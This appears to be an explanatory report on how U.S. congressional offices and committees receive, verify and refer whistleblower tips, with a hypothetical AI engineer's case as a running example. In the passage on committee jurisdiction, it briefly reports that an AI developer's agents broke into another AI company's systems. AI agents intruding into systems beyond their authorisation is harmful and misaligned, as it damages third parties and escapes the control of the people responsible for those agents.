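The ten FBI cases led to a public dispute in May 2026. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, wrote to the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, on 12 May. House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Classified Leaks, January 6, and Paying for Sex* (2026) summarizes his accusations that the Justice Department overrode the FBI's disciplinary process in nearly a dozen cases and paid agents who had lost their jobs or security clearances for serious misconduct. The Democrats said the agents were outspoken Trump supporters represented by Empower Oversight, and that Grassley's current staff took part in the settlement talks and "instructed" the department to pay.

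Grassley (2026) replied the next day in *Democrat Attacks Against Whistleblowers Are a Disgrace*. He said he had always been open about his help and asked why Democrats had waited nine months after the settlements to object. He added that some of the whistleblowers did not support Trump, and that an inspector general had cleared one whistleblower whom the FBI had wrongly linked to the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. He quoted the whistleblowers' lawyers, who said agencies commonly settle such complaints. He said his staff had fought for whistleblowers on his instructions and that he would not apologize for it.

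Nobody disputes that Grassley's staff took part. Courthouse News' *Democrats cry foul over top Senate Republican's role in DOJ deals* reports that his office said in August 2025 that it had "mediated" months of negotiations. An unnamed source told the outlet that it was highly unusual for congressional staff to be involved in settlement talks. The claim that Grassley's staff gave the department instructions is more serious, but the Democrats' press release doesn't include evidence for it, and Grassley quotes Politico as saying that the Democrats had not documented the sources of some of their claims. The public record also doesn't show whether each agent suffered retaliation or deserved discipline, and the answer may differ between agents.

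It is also unclear whether a career counts as restored if the agent is later fired again. Courthouse News reports that the FBI fired one of the reinstated agents again in December 2025 over unauthorized contact with the media. He was apparently one of the ten in Grassley's total.

An office that fights this hard is attractive to a whistleblower, but the other party may come to see the whistleblower as the senator's ally and start looking for reasons to doubt them. That would be a serious problem for an AI employee in January, when Grassley loses his committee's subpoena power and Democrats gain it.

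### Should the Senate have its own ombuds office?

No senator appears to have formally proposed an ombuds office for the Senate, and there is little public debate about one. Anyone weighing the idea has to rely mostly on the House's experience.

The best argument in favor is that many Senate offices would probably use it. Devine and colleagues report that most House offices used theirs in 2025. Senate aides face similar problems, and few have Grassley's experience to draw on. Even senators who care about the subject can miss basic facts. Roll Call's *Senators Push for Whistleblower Protections for Hill Staff* (2016) reports that McCaskill and some other caucus members did not know in 2015 that federal whistleblower protections excluded their own staff. McCaskill said she would have legislation drafted right away.

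A neutral office could also advise on how far staff should go in helping a whistleblower. If Senate guidance had covered settlement talks, Grassley's aides and their critics would at least have had a common standard to refer to.

The case against a Senate advisory office is that it might not change much. Senators have larger staffs than Representatives and can hire their own specialists. The House office's surveys provide little evidence that its advice has improved intake. If the Senate copied the House model exactly, the new office could not receive disclosures, so an AI engineer would still have to choose a senator to report to. Cost is a weaker objection, since the House office spends less than $1 million a year.

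A Senate office might be harder to set up than to keep. The Senate's standing rules continue from one Congress to the next, so an office written into them would not need renewal every two years. But if opponents tried to block the rule change, ending debate would take two-thirds of the senators voting. The Senate could instead create the office by an ordinary resolution, which would need fewer votes. For now, Senate aides can read the House office's public guides, but that office's mandate is to advise House staff, so Senate aides can't count on its help when a whistleblower calls.

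## Which committees take tips from company insiders?

Many committees invite tips from the public, but few can show that they have made serious use of evidence from company employees. The Senate Commerce Committee has the strongest record, because engineers from Boeing and General Electric (GE) helped it investigate aviation safety between 2019 and 2021. The Democratic staff of the House Oversight Committee ask for tips about corporate wrongdoing and give the most careful instructions for sending them. For most other committees, the only evidence that they take tips from company insiders is a broad jurisdiction or a line on a website.

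### Where to send a tip

These were the channels at seven likely committees in late 2026. "Unconfirmed" means that a channel may exist, but its details are not known.

| Committee | Republican staff (majority) | Democratic staff (minority) | Evidence of work with company insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Email | Separate email | Strong: the aviation inquiry |
| Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations | Email | Unconfirmed | Moderate: a mandate that covers companies, and a Boeing hearing |
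| Senate Finance | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Limited |
| Senate HELP | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Limited |
| House Energy and Commerce | Unconfirmed | Tip line | Limited: an old invitation to report on businesses |
| House Oversight | Web form | Web form and Signal, an encrypted messaging app | Moderate: Democrats invite corporate tips |
| House Science | Unconfirmed | Whistleblower page | Limited: recent appeals concern government |

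The Senate Commerce Committee's *Whistleblower* page gives one email address for the chairman, Ted Cruz, and another for the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, but has no form. The committee promises to keep a source's identity confidential unless the source asks otherwise, a firmer commitment than most committees make. But it invites people to make a "protected disclosure" and names only two laws, both of which protect federal employees. A company employee could mistakenly think those laws apply to her. The page also has no warning about using a work computer.

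The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations takes tips at the email address on Ron Johnson's website. A 2012 copy of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Subcommittees* page lists "corporate misconduct" as part of the subcommittee's mandate, and the subcommittee's own 2020 description adds computer fraud. In April 2024, when Democrats ran it, the subcommittee heard testimony from Sam Salehpour, a Boeing engineer who said the company had taken shortcuts in building its 787 airliner.

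Senate Finance and HELP are on the list mainly because of the subjects they cover. Finance would suit an employee with evidence of tax fraud. HELP covers employment, so it could take an interest in a developer that punishes employees for speaking up, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act is already before it. Neither committee is an obvious place to report a dangerous model. A whistleblower's lawyer would do best to phone the committee's staff and ask how they want to receive a first message.

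House Democrats seem to have built more tip lines than House Republicans. The House Litigation Task Force's *Whistleblower Tools*, a list from a group of House Democrats, links to ten committee channels and a general one at Oversight. One of the ten is at Energy and Commerce, which has perhaps the best claim to oversee AI products. In 2009, that committee's Republicans ran a page called *Tipline*, where they asked for information about "private business conduct" and let people send it anonymously. This evidence is old, but it shows that the committee's investigators once considered company tips a normal part of their work.

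The House Science Committee's name may attract an AI engineer, and its Democrats have a page called "Science & Tech Whistleblower," but their recent appeals have been about government. The House Science Committee Democrats ask on their website to hear from people whom President Trump fired or whose grants he canceled. The Republican majority has also used reports from inside agencies. In December 2025 the House Science Committee (2025) wrote to NASA and other agencies about reports of possible obstruction within their civil rights offices. This doesn't rule out a company case, but a committee that mostly hears from scientists at federal agencies may have little practice with one.

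Several committees outside the seven also take tips. The House Transportation Committee Democrats have a form for anonymous reports. When the form's page launched, Transport Topics' *House Transportation Panel Seeks Whistleblower Input* noted that it credited whistleblowers with exposing mismanagement by "private entities." On its own form, the House Financial Services Committee asks more narrowly about wasted tax money and misconduct by agencies. An employee who knew that an AI developer was misleading its investors might conclude from that form, perhaps wrongly, that the committee would not be interested.

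### Three forms compared

Three web forms show how much the experience of sending a tip can vary. Republicans and Democrats on the House Oversight Committee each have one, and Democrats on the Senate Homeland Security Committee have the third. Representative Tim Walberg's page, which closely follows the Ombuds office's template, is a useful comparison from a Member office.

| | House Oversight Republicans | House Oversight Democrats | Senate Homeland Security Democrats | Representative Walberg |
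|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the source stay anonymous? | Name optional, but email and phone required | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a warning that it may limit what staff can do |
| Encryption | Not mentioned | Recommends Signal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Attachments | No upload field | Signal can carry files | Not clear | Not clear |
| Warning about work devices | None | Yes, and about work Wi-Fi | None at the start | Yes |
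| Warning about classified material | None | Yes | None at the start | Yes, and about other restricted information |
| Promise of a reply | None | None | None at the start | None |

The Republican form, the House Oversight Committee's *Blow the Whistle*, is the shortest. It has fields for an agency or organization, which could be a company, the details, and the sender's contact information. Sources can leave out their names but must give a phone number, which can easily identify most people. An engineer could avoid this by using a prepaid phone and a new email account, but the form doesn't include that advice.

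The Democratic version, the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Report Potential Wrongdoing*, tells sources not to write from an employer's device or network, or during working hours. It calls Signal the most secure way to get in touch and suggests setting messages to disappear after a week. That setting protects a source if someone else gets hold of her phone, but it also deletes her own record of what she told Congress and when, which she may need to prove retaliation later. She should ask a lawyer before turning it on.

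The Democrats also say they will not share submissions with Republicans. This will reassure some people, but an employee who wants both parties to know has to write to each one separately.

The form from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's Democrats is the most thorough and the worst fit for a company employee. People must name a federal agency and can describe their connection to it only as current employee, former employee, contractor or job applicant. Someone at an AI developer without a government contract fits none of these. The form also asks for, but does not require, a job title, responsibilities and dates of employment. In a safety team of ten people, those answers would identify the source almost as surely as a name.

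Walberg's office asks people not to send classified information "or other information barred from release." An AI engineer might think the second phrase rules out her whole disclosure, since almost everything she knows about an unreleased model is confidential under her contract, though it may only refer to information that a law protects. None of these pages explains how to deal with trade secrets or nondisclosure agreements, even though The Signals Network warns that offices may be wary of receiving trade secrets. An engineer could avoid much of the problem by following the Ombuds office's advice to summarize first and hold back documents.

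The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds offers committees a web form, built with ordinary Microsoft software, that encrypts a tip between the source's browser and the committee's files. The starter pack that contains the Ombuds' *Template Whistleblower Confidentiality Policy* says that the House's cybersecurity office reviewed the process and found no security concerns, and that House staff can install Signal from the House's own app catalogs. House committees therefore have little technical excuse for relying on plain email. The public can't tell which committees have adopted the encrypted form.

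No page in the comparison clearly promises a reply, although the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Committee Starter Pack* advises staff to acknowledge each tip and say when they expect to follow up. The *Whistleblower Tipline* page of Rep. Tonko, a New York Democrat, is more candid than most. It tells people that the office can't guarantee any result, that they may correct their submissions, and that staff will ask permission before sharing them outside the office.

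Committee websites usually pass to the new majority, so when the majority changes in January, Democrats will probably take over the Oversight form that Republicans read in December. Anyone who writes around the new year should check whose staff will open the message.

### How Senate Commerce worked with aviation whistleblowers

Senate Commerce Committee staff worked with technical sources for years on the committee's aviation inquiry, under chairs from both parties. That is better evidence that a committee can work with such sources than a tip form, which shows only that the committee is willing to listen.

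Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Wicker Releases Committee’s FAA Investigation Report* (2020), whistleblowers began to contact its staff in April 2019, and the committee opened an investigation of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that certifies aircraft. *Wicker’s Investigation Reveals FAA Failures*, by Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chaired the committee, also describes people in the agency and the industry contacting him. Neither account mentions a public appeal for sources. News coverage of the crashes and the committee's known role in overseeing aviation seem to have been enough to prompt people to come forward.

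The first stage took 20 months. Staff heard from 57 whistleblowers, interviewed FAA employees and reviewed more than 15,000 pages of documents before Wicker published a 101-page report in December 2020. The whistleblowers came from government, universities and the aviation industry, but Wicker does not say how many were company employees. He also complained that the FAA had not fully cooperated, even after he sent it seven letters.

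Some allegations became public long before the final report. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Committee Releases Whistleblower Allegations of Misconduct* announced a fact sheet about managers at the FAA's Honolulu office during the investigation, and the committee had published another about the FAA's oversight of Southwest Airlines. Early publication can encourage other witnesses to come forward, but it can also help an employer identify the source, particularly in a small office. A source should therefore agree with committee staff in advance on what the staff may publish and when.

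Democrats took over the Senate Commerce Committee in 2021 and Cantwell became chair. Her staff continued the work and in December published their own 97-page study, the *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), 32 months after the first whistleblowers had come forward. It relies on seven people, who all agreed to be named. They included current and former engineers from the FAA and Boeing, a former Boeing manager and a former GE engineer. It isn't clear how many of them were among Wicker's 57.

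Senate Commerce Committee staff interviewed the seven sources repeatedly over several months and collected written statements from them. The sources explained the engineering as well as reporting the problems, and the committee says some of these conversations were meant "to further educate staff on their claims." The committee then published much of the raw material, which let readers check the staff's summary against what the sources had written. Its *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report and Appendices* includes a complaint that Martin Bickeboeller, who still worked at Boeing, had sent to the FAA, and a statement that Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, had written for Cantwell.

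The claims were detailed, and some resemble what an AI employee might report. Richard Kucera, the former GE engineer, said he had to test engines on the FAA's behalf while he was responsible for getting GE's engines through the same tests. An AI developer that evaluates its own models can put its staff in a similar position. Collins described an FAA engineer who had warned that the 787's lithium-ion battery could cause an uncontrolled fire if it had no fireproof enclosure. After battery fires grounded the aircraft, the FAA required a steel containment box.

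The committee left some technical questions to the FAA. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Releases Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), Cantwell asked the agency to review each allegation and open investigations where warranted. The companies could also respond, and some facts were still in dispute after publication. Shepardson, reporting for Reuters, quoted a GE spokesman who said the company had looked into the claims about its engine program and "found no undue influence."

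The committee says that five of the seven sources in its inquiry helped shape the aviation safety law that Congress passed in December 2020, which extended whistleblower protections to people who work for aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers. Industry engineers who spoke to the committee before then had no such statute written for their industry, so they took a risk similar to the one that AI employees take now.

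The case shows that a congressional committee can take complicated evidence from company engineers, keep working on it through a change of party control, and publish it in a form that others can examine. But not every technical tip will get the same treatment. These whistleblowers had the committee's attention because two aircraft had already crashed, while an AI employee may want to report a danger before anyone has been hurt. Cantwell could also send the engineering questions to the FAA, which has its own engineers, even if the report found that it had too few. No federal agency certifies AI models in the way the FAA certifies aircraft.

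### Which committees oversee AI developers?

No standing committee in either chamber has sole jurisdiction over AI. The main source on House jurisdiction is Rule X, reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*. It divides subjects among the standing committees and does not name AI. Each committee reaches AI developers through other subjects it already oversees.

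In the House, Energy and Commerce covers consumer protection and interstate commerce, so most complaints about an unsafe product arguably fall within its jurisdiction. Science oversees the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and tests some advanced models. Homeland Security covers cybersecurity, and Education and Workforce covers employment. Oversight has the most freedom, because House rules let it investigate almost any matter, including those under another committee's jurisdiction. In the Senate, Commerce covers both consumer products and technical standards, which makes it a simpler choice than any single House committee. Senate Judiciary, whose staff Grassley directs until January, is another option.

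A disclosure that contains more than one problem can fall under several committees. Suppose an engineer reports that her employer skipped a safety test, stored a powerful model insecurely, sold it to a federal agency and then demoted her for objecting. In the House, she could reasonably write to Energy and Commerce about the test, Homeland Security about the storage, Oversight about the sale and Education and Workforce about the demotion. Investigators at any one of them might see three of her four complaints as another committee's responsibility. She would probably do better to lead with the most serious problem and choose the committee that handles it.

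Lawyers sometimes deal with the overlap by writing to several offices at once. Empower Oversight (2024) sent one letter on behalf of several federal air marshals to four House bodies, three Senate bodies and the Senate Whistleblower Protection Caucus. This makes the letter less likely to go unread, but it also exposes sensitive information to many more people, and each office may assume that another has taken the lead. A company employee with weaker legal protection has more reason to hesitate before using this approach.

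Committees with overlapping responsibilities can act at the same time when a subject is in the news. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley used a subcommittee on disaster management to open an inquiry into OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the senior Democrat on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, sent OpenAI his own questions the same day. Few employees would have thought to report a hacking incident to a subcommittee on disaster management, but a lawmaker's interest in AI can matter more than the committee's name. The Signals Network says Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents in 2021, worked with offices that had focused on technology and also sat on the relevant committees.

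The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Committee Jurisdiction Tool* can help an employee choose a committee by matching her disclosure to House committees. She narrows down her situation through a series of menus on a public web page, and she can do this without telling anyone what she knows. The Ombuds office took the whistleblower laws in the tool from a survey by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

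The tool has gaps that matter for AI, in addition to the missing whistleblower statute. It doesn't cover the Senate, so it can't suggest the Senate Commerce Committee, which worked with the Boeing engineers. It also leaves out some House committees, including Appropriations, and every subcommittee. That excludes the Oversight subcommittee on cybersecurity and information technology, whose staff might well understand an AI disclosure better than the full committee's staff. The Ombuds office acknowledges that the tool is not exhaustive. It is a reasonable first step for someone who knows nothing about Congress, but a lawyer who has worked with the committees will usually give better advice.

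### The proposed select committee on AI

A chamber sets up a select committee for a particular subject, often for a limited time. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report from September 2026, says that Representatives Ted Lieu of California and Bill Foster of Illinois met Hakeem Jeffries before the midterm elections to discuss creating a select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona proposed something similar for the Senate.

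Democrats did win, but neither chamber had created the committee by early December. The new House could still include a select committee in the rules it adopts in January or create one later by a separate vote.

One reason to be skeptical of a new AI committee is that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps, according to the Journal report. That record concerns legislation, though, and a committee that never passed a bill could still investigate a company. The incoming House committee leaders who oppose the idea want to protect their territory, but their objection also has some merit, because a new committee would have to hire investigators and build trust with sources from scratch, while Energy and Commerce already has experienced staff.

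The House Select Committee on China, created in January 2023 to examine competition with that country, has its own email address for whistleblowers. The committee tells them to use personal devices, keep classified material out of their messages and consult a lawyer. An employee of an AI developer who has evidence that China is stealing the company's technology can already write to that address. A committee on AI could quickly set up a similar address and instructions.

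The harder decision would be whether to give an AI committee subpoena power, which a select committee has only if the House grants it. When Democrats created a select committee on the climate crisis in 2019, they did not let it issue subpoenas, partly because the chairs of existing committees wanted to protect their own authority. Without that power, an AI committee could hear from an engineer and publish her account, but it would have to ask another committee to subpoena the test records from her employer.

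## What happens to a tip after it arrives?

Each congressional office decides how to handle a tip, within a few rules, such as those on confidentiality and records. The two main sources of advice for staff are a 2019 report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, and the checklists and templates that the Ombuds office has written for House staff. Both divide the work into four steps: intake, prioritization, referral and follow-up.

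### Where the advice comes from

In 2018 the House Appropriations Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to identify good ways for Congress to work with whistleblowers. The resulting report, *Whistleblowers* (GAO-19-432, 2019), took about ten months to produce. Analysts interviewed staff from three congressional oversight committee offices and from the office of one member of the House Whistleblower Protection Caucus, as well as three advocacy groups and federal officials who handle disclosures. They also searched congressional websites for whistleblower pages and reviewed research published since 2008. Current and former congressional staff then commented on a draft.

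This method records what experienced people think works. It doesn't show that whistleblowers do better in offices that follow the advice, and GAO did not check how many offices followed it. The report covers only federal employees, contractors and grantees, so it leaves out anyone at an AI developer that takes no federal money.

GAO found that some committees and Members had a web form, hotline or email address for whistleblowers, while others had only their general contact details. The House Oversight Committee trained its own staff and gave them written guidelines on what to ask and which claims to prioritize. Staff at one committee said newcomers learned partly by watching experienced colleagues. But the committees that support all House or Senate staff told GAO they had no whistleblower training or policies for all staff, so how well prepared an aide was depended largely on where she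 worked. The House had created the Ombuds office only four months before GAO reported, so the gap may be smaller now, at least in the House.

Orr, in *Help Congress help whistleblowers*, an article for the advocacy group National Whistleblower Center, calls the system inconsistent and says even well-meaning staff may fail to keep a source's identity confidential. That is plausible, but Orr gives no data on how often it happens. He also says GAO suggested an ombuds office as a best practice, but GAO made no recommendations and mentioned the new House office in a footnote.

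### Who reads the message first

Ruth, a hypothetical engineer, works at an AI developer. Her company publicly promised to spend two weeks testing whether its new model could help people break into computer networks, but managers stopped the test after four days to protect a launch date three weeks away. Ruth objected and then got the worst performance review of her career. She describes all this in the general contact form on her Representative's website, and the message goes to the district office.

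The first person to read a tip may be quite junior. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' pack for district offices, *Best Practices for Working with Whistleblowers* (2025), has a workflow chart that begins with an automatic reply or a "front line intake/caseworker." In the office's 2025 survey, 64% of respondents worked in district offices, and Devine and colleagues list caseworkers, staff assistants and interns among them. "You never know what phone call you are going to take," one respondent wrote. Another, whose job title is more common on committees, said the training had helped the office's interns.

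The survey shows that some of the people who handle tips have a different main job. One, a district scheduler, said the training had made them more confident. The survey covered only staff who had dealt with the Ombuds office, so it can't show who handles most tips.

The office could mishandle Ruth's message within minutes. A caseworker who notices the bad review might treat the message as an employment dispute and reply that Congress can't help with those. An intern who notices "AI" might take it for another opinion about technology policy and send a form letter stating the Representative's views. Neither would be careless by the standards of ordinary constituent mail, but Ruth would probably conclude that the office had considered her warning and rejected it.

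The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds has tried to prevent this. Its *Template Whistleblower Case Management Procedures*, which a House office can adopt as its own policy, calls for front-office staff to know how to spot a possible whistleblower matter and pass it to a designated manager. The Ombuds office's *Guidance Documents & Templates* includes a guide for caseworkers on recognizing these matters, and a short video accompanies the guide. The survey respondent who asked for examples of whistleblower messages may not have seen these materials, or may have wanted something more detailed.

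A separate form also helps, because people who use it identify their own messages as whistleblower reports. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Digital Whistleblower Intake Form* lets a Member office collect the basic facts on its website and send them securely to its correspondence system. If Ruth's Representative had installed the form, her message would at least have been identified as a whistleblower's when it arrived.

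The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Guidance for Members on Working with Whistleblowers* distinguishes whistleblower matters from casework because they can last much longer, carry a risk of retaliation, and require confidentiality under House rules. If the caseworker followed her usual routine and wrote to the institution Ruth was complaining about, she would reveal to Ruth's employer that someone had gone to Congress.

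### The first conversation

Ruth is lucky, and the caseworker recognizes her message as a whistleblower report. The caseworker acknowledges it, tells Ruth when she can expect to hear more, and arranges a call. All the congressional staff GAO interviewed stressed the importance of speaking to whistleblowers by phone or in person. Oversight committee staff said a call helps them judge how serious a problem is and whether Congress can do anything about it.

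According to the Ombuds office, staff should explain before gathering information that they can't give legal advice, that retaliation is possible, and that an experienced lawyer can help. They should also give the usual warnings about work devices and classified material. Most sources will find this discouraging, but they need to know the risks before telling their story so they can decide whether to take them.

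Ruth and the caseworker next need to settle whether Ruth is a confidential or a public source, what the office may do with her information, and whether she wants to see a letter before it goes out. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Whistleblower Intake Checklist* also warns staff not to promise any action or timeline they aren't sure they can deliver. So the caseworker shouldn't tell Ruth that the Representative will get the test restarted, even to reassure her.

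For the rest of the call, staff follow the checklist and ask whether the source has a lawyer, who employs her, how she learned what she knows, whether colleagues could support her account, whom else she has told and what she wants from the office. Ruth says she wants the company to finish the test before the launch. Her answer is worth recording in her own words, so that everyone who handles the case later knows there is a deadline.

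GAO's version would serve Ruth less well. GAO first asks whether the person works for the federal government, receives a federal grant or works for a federal contractor, and then which agency is involved. An aide who relied on these questions might decide that Ruth doesn't count as a whistleblower. The Ombuds office, by contrast, wrote its template for sources from both the public and private sectors.

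### Why staff ask for a summary before documents

The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Congress' Obligations When Working with Whistleblowers* advises staff to start by asking the source to summarize the problem and explain how they learned about it, and to avoid requesting documents at first.

The main reason is legal risk to the source. A whistleblower may have no right to share trade secrets or other confidential material, although Congress is free to receive and use it. If Ruth sends the test logs and her employer finds out, it may accuse her of theft or sue her, and even a weak case could disrupt her career for years. Her nondisclosure agreement may or may not make an exception for Congress. Federal contractors' agreements must tell employees that they can report to Congress, and most modern private-sector whistleblower laws have similar requirements. There is still no federal whistleblower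 law specifically for AI employees.

The office also takes on some risk by getting involved, since a court case could lead to demands for its records or for testimony from its staff. The office may not need Ruth's copies, because a committee could ask the company for the same logs without mentioning her.

So Ruth explains by phone what the company promised, when the test began, who stopped it and which records would show this. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds advises whistleblowers to keep a first meeting to a short summary with a timeline, and to focus on the consequences for the public. For Ruth, that means explaining what an attacker might do with the model before describing the test in detail.

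The drawback of this approach is that a claim without documents is easy to set aside. A caseworker can see that four days is less than two weeks, but she can't tell whether the missing ten days mattered. That is partly for whoever checks the claim to work out, but the office has to decide whether to take Ruth seriously before anyone has checked much. Under the Ombuds office's workflow, staff can still take documents later, once they need them and have a secure way to receive them.

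### Recording the tip and setting its priority

After the call, the caseworker should open a separate file for Ruth in a secure tracking system and limit access to the people who need it. GAO advises staff to log every contact and attempted contact, along with later decisions and referrals. If the caseworker goes on vacation, a colleague can pick up the case without asking Ruth to start again. GAO also suggests checking the records for trends. If another engineer at the same company writes in the spring, the office may see the connection.

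The caseworker then briefs the manager, who decides with her how much priority to give the case. Under the Ombuds office's template, the Member has the final say on how the office uses the information. Staff consider whether:

- the matter involves whistleblowing, or retaliation for it
- it falls within the office's jurisdiction and priorities
- it is urgent, such as a threat to national security or public health
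- it involves a systemic breakdown in government or the private sector
- the whistleblower is a constituent.

Ruth does well on most of these. But each office fills in its own jurisdiction and priorities, and a Representative who works mainly on farming may have little interest in AI. GAO's suggested priorities favor her less because, apart from urgency and the wishes of the office's leadership, they concern the executive branch and problems across government.

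The caseworker's wording could matter as much as the criteria. A busy chief of staff is much more likely to read further after "company broke public promise to test model for hacking risk, launch in three weeks" than after "constituent unhappy with performance review after dispute over testing," though both describe the call accurately. And if the manager is traveling and sees the note ten days later, Ruth has lost nearly half the time before the launch, even though nobody has rejected her tip.

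### No duty to act, or to report a crime

If the manager decides not to act on Ruth's tip, the office hasn't broken any rule. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds explains that Congress has no legal obligation to act on a whistleblower's disclosure or to report criminal allegations to anyone else.

Federal employees have at least one route where the recipients of a disclosure have firmer duties than a congressional office does. If the Office of Special Counsel, an independent federal agency, finds a substantial likelihood that an employee's disclosure shows wrongdoing, it refers the matter to the head of the agency involved. GAO explains that the agency must then investigate and report back, and the whistleblower can comment on the result. Ruth can't use this process because she works for a private company, and congressional offices have no equivalent.

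The lack of a duty gives offices freedom that can help a whistleblower. They can look into conduct that is dangerous but legal, which may well describe Ruth's case. They can also run their own inquiry while an agency investigates, and they don't have to send a source's story to prosecutors against her wishes.

But it also means Ruth can't treat a report to Congress as a report to the authorities. If she tells a caseworker she thinks her company lied to investors about the test, the caseworker may listen carefully and never tell the Justice Department or a financial regulator. Ruth should ask what the office plans to do. If she wants an agency to know, she should contact that agency herself, with a lawyer's help.

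The Ombuds office advises congressional offices to explain their decision when they decline a case and to suggest other places the whistleblower could go. For Ruth, those would mostly be lawyers, support groups and other congressional offices.

### Consent and referral

Suppose the manager thinks the case is important but better suited to a committee. A referral means passing a matter to another committee, an agency or an inspector general. Staff should get Ruth's consent before they refer her case, introduce her to another office or act on the case themselves. The Ombuds office says it is generally better for whistleblowers to approach the next office themselves, ideally with a lawyer's advice.

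Consent to one step doesn't cover the next. Ruth might agree to a call with committee investigators but not to the committee sending her employer a letter. If only six people know that the test ended after four days, a letter that mentions "four days" would narrow the search for the source to those six, so staff should let her check a draft for accuracy and for details that could identify her. A broader letter asking how the company keeps its testing promises would be safer for her but easier for the company to answer vaguely.

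Most of this is advice, but the House's code of conduct does bar offices from publicly revealing a protected whistleblower's identity without written consent, with some exceptions. Naming Ruth in a private call to another congressional office doesn't seem to break that rule, so her confidentiality there depends largely on the office's own policy and on what she and the office agreed in their first conversation.

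Requiring consent also slows referrals. If Ruth stops answering her phone, staff who follow the template can't refer her case, even in an emergency. Requiring consent is a sensible default in most cases, since the source usually understands the risk of exposure better than anyone. It is harder to justify when the public is in danger and the launch is days away. Ruth and the caseworker could avoid the problem by agreeing in the first call what the office may do if it can't reach her.

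The referral can also go to the wrong committee. A caseworker who still sees this as a workplace problem might suggest Education and Workforce, and one who goes by committee names might suggest Science. Energy and Commerce is a better fit because the issue is product safety. If Science receives the case first, its staff can offer to pass it on, but they should check with Ruth again first, and she may have to repeat her story to people she doesn't know.

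The caseworker can call the Ombuds office for help, and House Oversight Committee staff told GAO that Member offices often consulted them about constituents' disclosures. Committees also sometimes work on a case together. Staff on a Senate oversight committee described working on one disclosure with another committee because that committee had jurisdiction over the agency involved.

### Following up and closing the case

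If an office takes Ruth's case, one named person should stay in touch with her, tell her when to expect news and contact her on that date even if little has happened. Staff should also ask her for help. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds encourages them to ask whistleblowers for help with obscure concepts, document requests and possible witnesses. Ruth could tell them what the company calls its test reports, so that they use the right name when they request documents.

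Staff should also keep asking about retaliation, which may come months later. They can send the employer a letter warning that it is illegal to retaliate against a congressional witness. This may help protect a source who is already public, but Ruth is still confidential, and the letter would reveal to her employer that she has been talking to Congress.

Eventually the office closes the case, perhaps because it has done what it can or because it has run out of time. The Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Closing Whistleblower Cases* recommends sending the whistleblower a written message that gives the reason, summarizes what the office did and says whether they may get in touch again. Without that message, Ruth might spend months waiting for an office that has stopped working on her case, when she could have tried another office.

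A case can also end when a Member loses an election. Information given to a Member's office belongs to the Member, and the Ombuds office says an office that is closing should securely destroy its whistleblower records, though it may return a source's files if that is safe. If Ruth had written in autumn 2026 to a Representative who then lost, her file could be gone by January. The outgoing staff could introduce her to the new Representative's office if she agreed, but they would have to remember to ask her while looking for new jobs.

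Committee files last longer because they are official House records. They go to the Clerk of the House at the end of each Congress and then to the National Archives. This preserves the history of a case, but it doesn't ensure that the next chair's investigators will continue the investigation.

### What offices are known to do

Ruth's caseworker mostly follows the advice. It is much harder to say how many real ones do.

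| Practice | What the guidance recommends | What is known about offices |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Every office should have them | GAO found guidelines at House Oversight but did not count offices that had them |
| Training | Staff who work with whistleblowers take the main course, and their manager earns a certificate | In 2025, 51% of House offices had someone take the main course and 8% had someone earn the certificate, according to Devine and colleagues |
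| Consent before referral | Always ask | Staff told GAO that offices regularly exchange referrals with consent, but nobody seems to have checked independently |
| A date for the next reply | Give a realistic one and keep to it | No figures |
| A written explanation when a case closes | Send one, even if the office did not pursue the tip | No figures |

The training figures probably understate how many offices have trained staff, because they leave out people who took a course in earlier years. They still suggest that few offices fully meet the template's standard. House staff also downloaded templates and other restricted materials from the Ombuds office's internal library almost 2,600 times in 2025, but a download doesn't show that anyone used the document.

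No public data show how quickly congressional offices answer whistleblowers or what share of tips they pursue. The Ombuds office leaves the reply time blank in its template so each office can choose its own. The "fast response times" that survey respondents praised were the Ombuds office's replies to them, not their own replies to whistleblowers.

GAO found no data on how many tips Congress receives in total, though a staff member at one office said it could receive hundreds a year. An office that received 300 a year would get about six a week, and with a few investigators it could look closely at only a small share of them. Oversight committee staff also told GAO that tips increase when a subject is prominent in the news. An employee of an AI company who writes just after a well-publicized incident may find staff more interested in the subject but with more messages to read.

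## How do staff check whether a tip is true?

Congressional staff have no standard test for a tip and no fixed level of proof to reach before they act on one. Careful investigators question the source closely, then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the source's word. This works well when outsiders can observe the problem, but much less well when only the company has the evidence.

Many aides learn these methods from outside trainers. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, has trained congressional staff since 2006. Another trainer is the Levin Center, named after Carl Levin, a Michigan Democrat who led many Senate investigations. Point of Order's *In Memoriam* (2025), a tribute to Levin's longtime investigator Elise Bean, says hundreds of staffers learned investigative techniques at the "boot camps" she set up there. The Levin Center's *Online tutorials* each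 last five to ten minutes and cover subjects such as investigating facts and writing up results.

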